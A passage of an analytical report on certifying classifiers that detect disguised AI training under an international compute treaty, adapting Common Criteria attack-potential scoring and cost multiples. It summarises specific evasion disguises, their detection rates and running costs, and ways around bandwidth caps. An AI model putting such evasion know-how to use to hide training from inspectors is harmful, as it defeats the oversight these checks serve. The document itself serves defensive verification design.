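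These evaders had to do extra computing to disguise their training. The results also depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They also left out equipment that could smooth the power draw before it reaches the meter.

Rahman and Tajdari speculate that energy use will become a more important clue as evaders learn to defeat the others, since training needs so much of it. But energy use is hard to convert into an amount of computing, because the energy per operation depends on the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power trace alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared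 capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Under the strictest conditions they considered, in which the verifier can also rerun the declared work, this figure fell to about 6%.

### What the papers record about the evaders

The papers contain only some of the facts that a laboratory would need for an attack-potential score.

| Test | What the evader knew | Hardware |
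|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | weaknesses of the previous classifier; in round five, its internals | up to eight chips; about 117 chip-hours for the whole study |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | not specified | one chip; about two hours of recordings |
| Kimpson | no tuning against the detector | one chip; about 23 hours of recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues (data-centre simulation) | the detector, its threshold and the meter | simulation, plus one chip to measure costs |

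None of the four papers reports how long the evaders worked, what experience they had, or how many ideas they abandoned. The missing time alone prevents a rating. On the general Common Criteria table, an attack by an expert with unlimited access, ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge scores 6 points if it took a day and 25 if it took more than six months. The classifier would earn no rating at 6 points, but at 25 it would count as resistant to attackers with up to High attack potential.

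A certifier could estimate some of the other factors, such as expertise and equipment. The researchers acted as the evaders, in teams of one to three, and a certifier would probably rate them as proficient or expert. Their equipment was modest. Rahman and Tajdari's study used 117 chip-hours, about one six-thousandth of the roughly 700,000 that a run of 10^24 FLOP would take.

The people who ran these attacks also built the classifiers. They may have attacked their own work too gently, as developers of other machine-learning defences often have, and the papers don't include enough information to rule this out. A log of working days, team members' backgrounds and failed attempts would take very little effort to keep, and would let a certifier score the results.

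### How a state's attempt might differ

The 20 families are limited to what a small team thought of and could build with standard tools. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all their disguises in PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and did not test what an evader could do by rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chip. A state could hire specialists to do this. It could also spend months testing disguises against a copy of the classifier, then use only one that evaded it.

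Gargiulo and Kulp had read the earlier paper, and their hardest disguise corresponds to the hardest one in it, so their disguises do not help much in estimating how many families remain undiscovered.

On the other hand, a state would face constraints that these tests mostly ignore. It has to end up with a useful model, and Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted less than three minutes on average, too short to show whether disguised training can produce one. The disguise that did best in both studies changes only a small part of an existing model, which limits what the model can learn, so it may be unsuitable for building a powerful model from scratch. If a treaty banned only runs that build powerful models from scratch, a certifier might reasonably leave this disguise out, and the lowest held-out rate in Rahman and Tajdari's test would then be 59% instead of 43%.

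Disguising a workload from one sensor may make it easier to detect with another. Rahman and Tajdari measured the power draw of a whole desktop computer during 49 of their workloads. Some disguises made the components other than the graphics chip work much harder, drawing 180–230 watts compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. Readings from the chip did not show this increase.

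Disguised training could be easier or harder to detect at larger scale. Multi-chip disguises were among the easiest to catch, which Rahman and Tajdari attribute to the distinctive way chips exchange data during training. But their largest setup had eight chips in one machine, and a forbidden run might use thousands of chips in many machines. Accuracy also depended on which chips the training data came from. A classifier trained on data from eight chip models labelled more than 99% of undisguised work correctly on the ninth, but classifiers trained on data from a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. All the tests used Nvidia hardware, so they do not directly show how well the classifiers would work on chips from other makers, such as Huawei, that a monitored facility might use.

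All these detection rates also assume the readings are genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, asked what a monitor could learn if the operator might have altered both the chip and its host computer. Their monitor sends the chip puzzles and times the answers, which tend to arrive later when the chip is busy with other work. One puzzle requires the chip to keep 60 gigabytes of random data in its own memory. If the data is in the host computer's memory instead, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The researchers ran the puzzles alongside ordinary language models, not disguised training, and did not measure error rates. Their method can show that a chip is busy, but an operator permitted to run inference can say that inference is the reason.

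## Scoring a state that disguises training

Even with a log of working days and failed attempts, a laboratory would have to decide how many points the effort is worth. The Common Criteria tables give points for things that most attackers lack, such as specialist skills, expensive tools and months of free time. A state that trains large AI models already has chips, staff and money, and it can wait for years. An attack whose requirements would seriously hinder a card thief may therefore pose no obstacle to a state, even though it earns the same points.

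### Time and labour

Points for time stop increasing after six months in the general table and after four in the smartcard table. A disguise that took seven months to devise therefore gets the same points for time as one that took five years, although a state could easily plan over the longer period.

A laboratory would struggle to justify even a rating at the top of the existing scale, because ENISA wants measurements behind any long estimate and a failed search for a disguise produces no trend to extrapolate. A long training run would be much easier to document, because its length can be calculated from the amount of computing and the speed of the chips, although the search is the better sign of how strong the classifier is.

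The tables also measure calendar time instead of labour. Suppose 200 specialists in the same field find a working disguise in three weeks. On the general table, their attack scores 4 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 10, because experts in one field count as one expert. A single expert who needed five months would score 15 + 6 = 21. The team did about 28 times as much work as the single expert, but its attack scores less than half as many points. This matters little for bank cards, because thieves rarely employ such large teams, but a state can. Attacks on software also suit large teams because each person can work on a separate copy of the software.

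### Expertise and equipment

Common Criteria adds points when an attack requires an expert, which makes sense when most attackers don't have one. But any state that can train a model above a treaty's threshold already employs people who understand training in depth, so needing their expertise adds very little difficulty. The expertise factor is still useful for identifying disguises that need rarer skills, such as detailed knowledge of the software that runs inside the chip.

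Equipment is harder to classify because ENISA's equipment list and price bands conflict. The list classes a high-end GPU card as standard equipment. But if 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000, one costs about $31,000, which falls in the price band for specialised equipment. A server with eight of them costs a little over €200,000, which makes it bespoke. The same hardware can therefore be standard, specialised or bespoke, depending on whether the laboratory uses the list or the price, and on whether it counts chips or servers.

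ENISA also advises that an attack with bespoke equipment should rate at least Moderate. If a laboratory classified equipment by price alone, an eight-chip server would count as bespoke, and any disguise that needed one would reach that grade, even if it took little expertise or time to devise. Laboratories may reconsider the category when attackers can rent the equipment, and cloud companies rent out such servers.

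The Common Criteria definition of standard equipment suits this purpose better. It covers equipment that the attacker can readily obtain, which may be part of the product under attack. The monitored servers fit this definition because the operator needs them to run the training it is hiding.

The disguise is mostly software, and ENISA lets laboratories score complex software written for an attack either as bespoke equipment or as time and expertise. Giving points for both would count the same work twice.

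### Access under observation

A state needs two kinds of access, which the tables do not separate. It needs chips and a copy of the classifier to practise on while it devises a disguise, and it then needs to run the disguised training in a facility that inspectors monitor.

A state could easily practice evading the classifier if it had a copy. The draft treaty led by the United States and China would allow small training runs and leave clusters of up to 16 H100s outside the monitored facilities. Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight chips at once, so a state could repeat experiments on that scale without breaking the treaty. Ruiz Gualda expected laboratories to keep up better with attackers when a product is kept in a restricted environment. But a classifier on a state's own premises is freely available to that state, the likely evader, even if it looks restricted to outsiders.

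The real run is different because somebody may notice it. The general table gives its lowest score only when access carries no risk of detection, and it gives 10 points when the attacker needs access for a month or more. In one Common Criteria example, an attack requires two weeks at a site that guards patrol regularly. The attack fails because an intruder cannot stay there that long unnoticed.

With a workload classifier, however, the main means of detection is the classifier itself. If a disguise already defeats the classifier, an evaluation laboratory cannot add points for the risk that the classifier will detect it. Other safeguards, such as inspectors or whistleblowers, could justify points, but the certificate would then depend on them and have to list them among its assumptions.

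Frequent classifier updates could limit the time a state has to devise a disguise. If devising one takes a month and inspectors install a substantially different classifier every two weeks, the disguise is out of date before the state can use it. This works only if the old disguise fails against the new version, and each new version would need its own test.

### Should inside knowledge earn points?

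Rahman and Tajdari considered evasion by cloud tenants, who rent chips and hide training from the company that owns them, and by hardware operators, who hide training from an outside regulator. Their white-box evader has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier, which they call a disaster scenario for governance. They are fairly optimistic about recovering from it, because training the classifier on some white-box attacks made it better at detecting others. They also want further rounds to find out whether an evader with inside knowledge can always win.

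A 2026 forum post argues that states that distrust each other will insist on inspecting the classifier before they accept it, so an evader will receive it under the agreement and won't need to steal it. On this view, the white-box case is the baseline, and a classifier's strength has to come from physical signals that are hard to fake.

Whether a state needs to see the whole classifier depends on what it fears. A state that fears espionage might accept a secret classifier on terms like those Baker and colleagues describe for running secret tests on a country's models and data without exposing the models or data. The country first examines the program that will run the tests and confirms that the program can release only a tiny amount of information, such as a pass or a fail. The country does not have to see the tests, and Baker and colleagues note that showing it more of them could make cheating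 easier.

The other fear is a false accusation, and a one-word output makes that fear worse. A government that cannot examine the program behind an alarm cannot tell an honest error from an invented charge. It would want to run the classifier on the same readings to see why the alarm went off. This need for access is the strongest reason to treat white-box evasion as the baseline.

Even if both sides agreed to secrecy, it might not last. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI developers could protect valuable techniques from theft. These techniques are often compact, and employees can give them away in casual conversation. The participating experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. A classifier's most important clue can be just as compact. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra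 rule, which checks for a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, can be stated in one sentence. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited others to attack it, so a state could obtain that version without a spy.

The two positions partly concern different evaders. A cloud company can reasonably hope to keep its classifier secret from customers, and theft of the classifier would be a disaster for the company. A treaty body should expect a state to learn the design anyway.

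The choice greatly affects the score. Suppose an expert with ordinary equipment and a published design finds a disguise within a month. On the general table, the attack scores 10, and the classifier resists only Basic attackers. If the same attack required critical knowledge of the design, it would score 21, and the classifier would resist attackers up to Moderate. On the smartcard table, the laboratory can even mark an attack "not practical" if it needs information that exists only on highly secured systems, which brings a High rating whatever the other points are. A developer could then earn the top grade against white-box attacks by keeping the classifier on such systems.

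ENISA's rules exclude information that the developer shares with authorised laboratories and certification bodies, because those organisations have to protect it. The same exception would be unsafe under a treaty, because some inspectors and experts would work for a possible evader. The simplest solution is to give the red team the complete design, as Kimpson and colleagues did with their simulated evader, and score that knowledge as zero.

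### What could stay secret

The forum post proposes publishing the algorithm but keeping the measurement schedule and the choice of samples secret. Cryptographers similarly assume that an opponent knows everything about a cipher except the key. The owner of a stolen key can replace it within minutes, but a new cipher takes years to design and test. Inspectors could likewise draw a new random schedule after a leak or before every audit.

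A secret schedule helps most with checks that take too many resources to run all the time, such as repeating a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. Suppose inspectors repeat 2% of the jobs, chosen at random after the operator has declared them, and each repetition exposes a false declaration. An operator who makes 200 false declarations then has about a 98% chance of being caught (1 − 0.98^200). If the operator knows in advance which jobs the inspectors will choose, the chance drops to zero.

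Checking at random moments adds little to a classifier that reads the chips every second, because the evader already has to keep up the disguise the whole time.

A schedule that inspectors have not yet drawn doesn't fit the table's knowledge factor either, because spying can't reveal it. The evader has to rely on luck, and the detection rate should account for that chance.

### One evasion, 31 points or 13

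Equipment and time can change a score more than anything the red team does. In a hypothetical case, a team of experts in one field uses the classifier's published design to devise a disguise in three weeks. Ordinary engineers then follow the team's instructions during the forbidden run, which takes five months in a monitored data centre. The scores below are only illustrative because ENISA limits the table to smartcards and similar devices. Design knowledge, samples and open samples score zero in both columns.

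| Factor | Servers and run count as effort | Servers and run do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | under one month: 3 | under one month: 3 |
| Identification: expertise | expert: 5 | expert: 5 |
| Identification: equipment | bespoke: 5 | standard: 1 |
| Exploitation: time | over four months: 10 | no added time: 0 |
| Exploitation: expertise | proficient: 2 | proficient: 2 |
| Exploitation: equipment | bespoke: 6 | standard: 2 |
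| Total | 31 | 13 |
| Classifier resists attackers up to | High | no rating |

The disguise, the team and the classifier are the same in both totals, so the 18-point difference comes entirely from how the laboratory classifies the servers and the run. If it counts only the servers as bespoke, the total is 21, and if it counts only the length of the run, the total is 23. Both scores are in the Enhanced-Basic range, although ENISA's minimum for bespoke equipment would raise the first to Moderate.

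The general table has the same problem. Counting the run and the price of the servers gives 17 for time, 6 for expertise and 7 for equipment, a total of 30, which is enough for High. Without the run and the server price, the total is 10, and the classifier resists only Basic attackers.

A reasonable argument for the higher score is that the attack arguably takes five months. Common Criteria includes in elapsed time the effort an attacker has to sustain while mounting the attack. If the disguise fails in the fourth month, the attack fails, because the state has no finished model until the run ends.

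But the state would need the same five months and the same servers if nobody were monitoring it. A broken classifier that never raises an alarm shows why counting them is an error. No one has to devise a way to defeat it, so identification takes under an hour. If proficient engineers run the training on bespoke servers for five months, identification scores 0 + 2 + 5 = 7 and exploitation scores 10 + 2 + 6 = 18. The total is 25, so the broken classifier is certified as resistant to Moderate attackers. Excluding the servers and the run lowers the score to 7, which earns no rating.

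The lower reading of the original example is therefore right. A treaty body could settle this in advance with a rule to score only the effort that the evasion adds beyond what the same training run would take if carried out openly. The weeks spent devising and testing the disguise would count, as would equipment that an open run doesn't need, such as hardware installed to smooth the power draw. The servers and the normal length of the run would not count.

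If the disguise slows the run, the state needs extra months for that run and for every later one. A certificate should report this recurring delay separately from the effort of devising the disguise.

A long run often gives the classifier more chances to catch the evader, but the detection rate already includes those chances, because the certificate specifies how soon the classifier must raise the alarm. Giving the higher score for them would count them twice. Extra time also doesn't always help. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, some disguised runs would have escaped detection however long they lasted.

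Under the rule, the smartcard table can give a low score to a disguise that was very hard to devise. Several kinds of experts might spend five years devising a disguise that ordinary engineers can then switch on at once with ordinary equipment. Identification scores 6 + 7 + 1 = 14 and exploitation 2 + 2 = 4, and the total of 18 earns the classifier only a Basic rating. On the general table, the same disguise scores 19 for time and 8 for expertise, and the total of 27 is enough for High. A treaty body that adopted the rule would have to set its own thresholds, because neither table's thresholds were made for attacks whose whole difficulty is in the research.

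### Beyond High

The label "Beyond High" starts at 25 points on the general table. One expert with ordinary equipment can reach that score in a little more than six months, although the name suggests an intelligence agency. A project with a thousand experts and a five-year budget gets the same label.

The Beyond High label is just as vague in a certification report. CSEC asks evaluators to report residual weaknesses, which at AVA_VAN.5 are those rated Beyond High. A reader could not tell from the label alone whether exploiting a weakness takes one patient specialist or the resources of a large state.

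Common Criteria also has a procedure for choosing which level to demand. Whoever writes the requirements scores each type of attacker who must not succeed, then chooses a level that covers the highest score. A state with more than six months, several kinds of experts and several kinds of bespoke equipment scores 19 + 8 + 9 = 36, even with no points for inside knowledge or access. AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, covers attackers only up to 24 points, so no existing level is high enough if the threat is such a state.

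This procedure scores the means an attacker has, while a laboratory scores the effort an attack needs. The two scores are easy to confuse because they use the same table and names. If a classifier is certified up to High, the laboratory found no successful disguise below 25 points. A state with 36 points' worth of means can attempt disguises that need more than that, so the certificate does not show that the state would fail. The confusion does less harm for bank cards, because few thieves have the means that the top grade assumes.

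Common Criteria also allows the requirements to state the attacker's motivation explicitly. A government that has decided to risk breaking a treaty over a powerful AI model is probably nearly as motivated as an attacker can be, so it is prudent to assume it will use whatever means it has.

Effort still matters when the evader has the resources for it, because large projects are harder to keep secret. Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. For example, if each participant independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be about 5% with five participants and about 87% with 200. A classifier that forces a state to involve 200 people instead of five could therefore be very valuable, even if the state has thousands of engineers to choose from.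 The existing tables would not reflect this improvement if all the participants had the same kind of expertise.

### Grading the attacker

Another approach starts with the attacker's resources. In a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five classes of "operational capacity" to describe who might steal an AI model's weights. The classes range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced nation-state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each is for each class.

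The top class, OC5, covers the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Nevo and colleagues describe such an operation as comparable to up to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure the state has built over decades, and they have its legal protection. If "years" means only two, 1,000 people would supply 24,000 person-months of labour, about 8,000 times the three person-months that ENISA suggests for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5.

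OC5 describes a treaty evader much better than "Beyond High" does, because it specifies the number of people and the budget. It also separates a state's top priorities from its routine operations, and secretly training a banned model could well be a top priority.

In later RAND work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match five levels of protection for AI techniques to these five classes of attacker, and identify 44 ways to attack. Their framework describes what it would take to protect a given technique against an attacker of a given class. They leave the choice of class to the organisation, which may want stronger protection for its model weights than for its techniques. A treaty body could similarly demand protection against OC5 for the classifier's readings and accept less for its training data, if exposing that data would help an evader only slightly.

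The drawback is that a class describes an attacker without providing a way to test a defence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their levels on expert judgement, published research and an analysis of gaps in the earlier framework. No laboratory can hire 1,000 world-leading specialists for several years to check whether a classifier withstands an OC5 attacker. A certificate claiming that it does would rest on an argument about the design, supported by a much smaller test.

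Such an argument may be possible for some parts of the system. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities to protect AI models from the most advanced states. The design relies on simple, purpose-built components, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as specified. It also limits connectivity and keeps the software fixed. Similar methods could help protect the classifier's readings against forgery. They help much less with ensuring that it classifies workloads correctly, because a proof that the software runs correctly does not establish that every kind of disguised training looks different from inference.

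The two kinds of scale work best together. The treaty would name the class of evader it is concerned about, and the laboratory would report how much effort its red team spent and which successful disguise took the fewest resources. Governments could then compare the red team's effort with what the evader could spend. For example, if ten experts tried for six months and failed, the classifier has withstood 60 person-months of effort, but the evader may have thousands of person-months available.

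### What the factors are still good for

There is still a good case for recording the five factors for each test. A laboratory that had to fill in a table of them would have to state how long the evaders worked, which the main 2026 papers left out. It would also have to state what the evaders knew, whether they could practise on a copy, and which equipment they used only for the disguise. Two laboratories that disagreed about a score could then find which factor was responsible.

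Common Criteria lets certification authorities replace the general method of calculation, and GlobalPlatform (2026) offers a precedent for writing new rules. Its planned method for software attacks is to include a procedure for cases in which evaluators cannot demonstrate that a weakness is exploitable. A table for disguised training could keep the familiar factors and change what they measure:

| Factor | What to record for a state evader |
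|---|---|
| Time | calendar time and person-months spent on devising and testing the disguise, without the normal length of the run |
| Expertise | number of people in each field, including those needed during the run |
| Knowledge | full design given to the red team, with no points for secrecy |
| Access | copies of the classifier, practice chips, and safeguards other than the classifier |
| Equipment | only what an open training run would not need, plus the computing used for practice |

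This record would allow useful comparisons even if no classifier can withstand a state. Suppose two red teams of equal size and skill each have six months and full access to a different classifier. One finds a reliable way to disguise training within a day, and the other needs five months. The second classifier is the better choice against an evader with the same means, although a large state might defeat both. The comparison requires equal searches, because a classifier that nobody has seriously attacked will always appear to take the most effort to evade.

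The ranking is less clear when one disguise is harder on some factors and easier on others. A disguise that needs two people for a year is harder for an evader in a hurry, while one that needs 50 people for a month is harder to keep secret. Treaty parties should see the entry for each factor, because a total would not show this difference.

A modest grade can also narrow the list of suspects. A cloud tenant or small company may have only a few engineers, a few weeks to prepare and no copy of the classifier. If the classifier withstands such evaders, inspectors could concentrate on the governments and large developers that might still defeat it.

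## The running cost of evasion as a second measure

Disguised training usually makes slower progress than open training. Attack potential leaves out this slowdown, which lasts as long as the training does.

### The throughput penalty

Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much their four disguises slow training. They define the throughput penalty, P, as the share of training speed the evader loses, with speed measured in tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At a penalty of P, the same training takes 1/(1 − P) times as long, or needs roughly that many times as many chips to finish on schedule.

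| Disguise | Throughput penalty | Time or chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 28.1–55.8% | 1.4–2.3 times |
| Throttling | 39.1–41.7% | 1.6–1.7 times |
| Mixing training with inference | 48.1–56.2% | 1.9–2.3 times |
| Mixing a light form of training with inference | 33.8–69.3% | 1.5–3.3 times |

The classifier caught nearly every trace of the first three disguises, so the 28.1% at the low end is not the running cost of a successful evasion. The running cost of evading the classifier once it has the extra rule against the fourth disguise is unknown.

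The range also comes from only four models, with about 4 to 21 billion parameters (weights), fine-tuned on a single chip. For the first and fourth disguises, the penalty fell as model size increased. The fourth disguise's penalty was 69.3% on the smallest model and 33.8% on the largest. Four models can't establish a trend, and the largest has a different design from the others. But if the pattern continued, the penalty for hiding a much larger run would be lower than in these tests.

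The measured slowdown also depends on the baseline. The fourth disguise uses LoRA, a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights and normally runs much faster than full fine-tuning. Gargiulo and Kulp compare the disguised version with full fine-tuning, so an evader who wanted only LoRA would lose more speed than the table shows.

Rahman and Tajdari call evasion economically unviable for the largest and most capable models, but they did not measure the cost penalty. Running at 1.4 to 3.3 times the normal cost is a serious expense for a company, but it hardly makes evasion unviable for a state.

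### Speed is not the whole cost

In the data-centre simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise let the chips process as many tokens per second as before, but the model learned less from each one. The researchers measured this loss by training a small language model of 30 million parameters with and without the disguise. Training with the first version of the disguise took 267% more computing to reach the same prediction error, and training with the second took 93% more. Tuning the training settings for the second version reduced the extra computing only to 81%.

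A certifier who measured only speed would have recorded a penalty of zero for both. A better measure is the total computing needed for an equally good model, relative to an open run. If Δ is the extra share of tokens the model needs, this cost multiple is:

M = (1 + Δ) / (1 − P)

The first version has a cost multiple of 3.67 and the second 1.93. Using a multiple also avoids confusion between definitions of slowdown. Kimpson and colleagues express a slowdown as extra time per token, so training at half speed is a 100% slowdown by their definition and a 50% slowdown by Gargiulo and Kulp's, but the multiple is 2 under both.

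Some disguises cost money but take no computing. An operator could install energy storage that evens out the power draw before it reaches the meter. That would leave M at 1, although the operator would have to buy and maintain the equipment and would lose some energy. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the storage and the chips. A certificate should list such costs separately.

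### What the multiple means for a treaty

Hiring more experts does not make a given disguise any cheaper to run, though they may find a cheaper one. The multiple also has a unit that relates to what the treaty forbids. If N chips each perform s useful operations a second for a time T, the hidden training is worth N × s × T / M. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip performs about 1.26 × 10^22 in a year. The parties can then calculate how large M has to be to keep a year of hidden training below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP:

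| Chips used for hidden training | Cost multiple needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 126 |
| 100,000 | 1,261 |

Gargiulo and Kulp's highest multiple, 3.3, would be enough for about 260 chips. In a larger facility, it would only delay the evader. A thousand chips would take 94 days to reach the limit instead of 29.

A determined state might well accept that. To finish in the original 29 days, it would need about 2,260 more chips, which would cost roughly $70 million at $31,000 each. The most capable class of attacker defined by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues has a budget of up to $1 billion.

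The state could also let the run take longer. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the longest run worth attempting. There is a limit because, in a fast-moving field, a developer who starts later with better chips, better software and more money will overtake a very long run. The limit is 1/(h + s + i), where h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. That gives about 4.5 months at present, but about two years under a treaty that slowed all three. At a multiple of 3.3, a run that takes two months in the open would take about six and a half months, which is too long today but well within the limit under the treaty. A treaty that slows AI progress therefore makes the running cost of evasion easier to bear.

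A modest multiple still has some value, because Rahman expects whistleblower programmes, inspections and financial intelligence to be more likely to detect a longer operation. Using more chips avoids the delay but makes the operation more visible.

### A two-part rating

A certificate could report the effort to devise a disguise alongside the cost of running it. With numbers chosen for illustration, it might read:

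With full knowledge of the classifier, the red team needed five person-months to devise a disguise that cut the detection rate below 95%. Producing an equally good model with that disguise took 2.2 times as much computing as an undisguised run.

One pair of figures for effort and running cost may not be enough for a certificate. Suppose that in a single person-month the red team finds a disguise that triples the chip-hours a run needs, and that after 12 person-months it finds another that multiplies them by only 1.4. An open run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the first disguise adds 1.4 million chip-hours to every run and the second adds 280,000. A state would probably invest the extra 11 person-months, especially if it planned several runs. But an attack-potential rating is based on the disguise that takes the least effort, which here is the one that adds more chip-hours.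 The certificate should therefore list every disguise that no other disguise beats on both effort and running cost.

It could also include a plot of detection rate against cost multiple, with a point for each disguise. Four settings from the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues illustrate what such a plot would add:

| Disguise | Cost multiple | Five-minute windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest strategy, first version | 3.7 | 45% |
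| Strongest strategy, second version | 1.9 | 27% |
| Timing strategy, moderate setting | 2.6 | 76% |
| Timing strategy, stronger setting | 4.8 | 88% |

The second version is both the cheapest and the hardest to detect, so an evader would have no reason to choose another. With the timing strategy, the evader who paid more was easier to catch. An average cost over all the disguises would hide both facts. The plot would also let each government look up the cost of evasion at the detection rate it considers acceptable.

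Like an attack-potential score, the measured cost covers only the disguises that somebody tried. The lowest known cost of cutting detection below half fell from 3.7 to 1.9 with the second version alone, and a red team with more time might find a disguise with an even lower cost. The learning costs also come from a model thousands of times smaller than those a treaty would concern.

### Limits on the connections between chips

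Because the costs of evasion measured so far are low, some designers want to impose a much higher one directly, using mechanisms that slow training down instead of recognising it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested such a mechanism in a project supervised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Servers training one model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while servers running separate copies of a finished model exchange little data. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training needs about 100,000 times as much traffic between servers as inference does. A cap between those two levels would slow down training but not inference.

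Their test used two servers with two chips each. Ordinary training sent 2–3 gigabytes a second between the servers, text generation about 10 kilobytes, and image generation up to 700 kilobytes. They proposed a cap of 1 megabyte a second. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method designed to need little communication. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still exceeded the cap and set off the alarm.

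Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that reasonable limits would slow training by a factor of perhaps 100, but did not measure the slowdown. Their traffic figures allow a rough check. Sending 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 1.4 hours, while sending 100 gigabytes at the capped rate takes about 28 hours. If the two runs would otherwise last equally long, the cap slows the low-communication method by a factor of about 20.

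They acknowledge several weaknesses. Their version runs as software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. The cap has no effect on training that fits within one group of connected chips. It may also work poorly against LoRA, which sends fewer updates, and against reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of its time generating attempts at a task.

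### Traffic shaping

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate design and estimates a slowdown of at least 350 times. The company is describing its own product idea, which nobody had built or attacked at the time of publication. Claude, an AI model, produced the calculations.

The design divides a data centre into pods, each just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. In the company's example, a pod is a rack of 72 chips. A device caps each pod's outside traffic at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second, and a router sends incoming requests to pods at random, so one pod cannot choose to send data to another.

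The estimate assumes an evader who wants to train a model of 60 trillion parameters, about ten times the size of the largest current ones. Such a model would have to be spread over at least 16 pods. Without the limits, each pod would train on 12,000 tokens a second. For each token, data has to cross the 15 boundaries between pods once in each direction, or 30 times, and each crossing carries about 8 kilobytes after compression. Only one delivery in 16 reaches a pod that can use it. The slowdown is the traffic needed divided by the useful traffic allowed:

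(12,000 × 30 × 8,192) / (125,000,000 / 16) ≈ 377

The random router accounts for a factor of 16 in the slowdown. If the operator could choose which pods sit behind which router, the slowdown would fall to about 24 times, so Lucid Computing wants auditors to assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly. Raising the cap tenfold would divide the slowdown by ten. The company's central estimates are 1,000 to 10,000 times, but in the appendix it claims only at least 100 times, to allow for techniques not proven at this scale.

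The estimate does not apply to fine-tuning or to any model that fits in one pod. This is a serious gap for the draft treaty, which sets its limit far below the current frontier. By the company's figures, a pod performs 2.88 × 10^17 useful operations a second, so it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need about 5.4 terabytes of memory for training, and a pod's fastest memory alone holds 13.5 terabytes. Traffic shaping would not slow that run. The design suits an agreement that forbids only models larger than today's.

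It also burdens honest operators, because pods could only answer requests. A model that searches the web or runs code would have to do so through separate machines outside the pod.

| Source | Training affected | Cost multiple | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | fine-tuning of small models on one chip | 1.4–3.3 | measured |
| Kimpson and colleagues | training a very small model from scratch | 1.9–3.7 | measured |
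| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | large-scale training across servers | about 100 | suggested, not measured |
| Lucid Computing | training a model ten times the current largest | at least 350 | calculated |

These multiples don't belong on one scale, because they concern different kinds of training. The last two also assume that the operator cannot bypass the cap, so a certificate for such a mechanism would still need an attack-potential rating for the equipment that enforces it. Existing hardware laboratories could provide that rating.

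### How the cost erodes

New training methods could lower the cost of working under a bandwidth cap. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations in which its method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training. With *SPICE* (2026), another low-communication method, training speed barely changed when the connection slowed from 10 gigabits a second to 1, the cap Lucid Computing proposes. The comparison with Lucid's proposal is loose because a 72-chip pod computes very fast and the random router would also hinder training.

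Better algorithms and data also reduce the computing needed for a given capability, whether or not the training is disguised. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If the need falls by a factor of g each year, progress offsets a cost multiple M after log M / log g years:

| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Multiple of 3.3 offset after | Multiple of 350 offset after |
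|---|---|---|
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 times (low end of its range) | 1.7 years | 8.5 years |
| 1.5 times (Rahman's assumption under a treaty) | 2.9 years | 14 years |

Epoch AI stresses how uncertain these rates are, and suspects that some of the gains appear only in very large runs, which a hidden run might not match. The parties would still have to keep lowering the treaty's limit, as *The Closing Window* (2026) argues, and a lower limit requires a higher multiple. The stock of chips also matters, because a country's capacity for a sudden secret advance grows with its installed computing even during a pause, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out. If the number of chips doubles, a fixed multiple gives half as much time.

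An evader can also avoid the monitored chips altogether. Rahman estimates that spreading a run of 10^25 FLOP over many small, unmonitored sites would cost about three times as much as running it in one place, and considers this "not a substantial barrier to feasibility". Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, where disguising the work would add nothing to the evader's running cost. A multiple of 350 in the monitored data centres would therefore mostly push the evader towards unmonitored sites.

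## How new attacks and AI assistance lower an old rating

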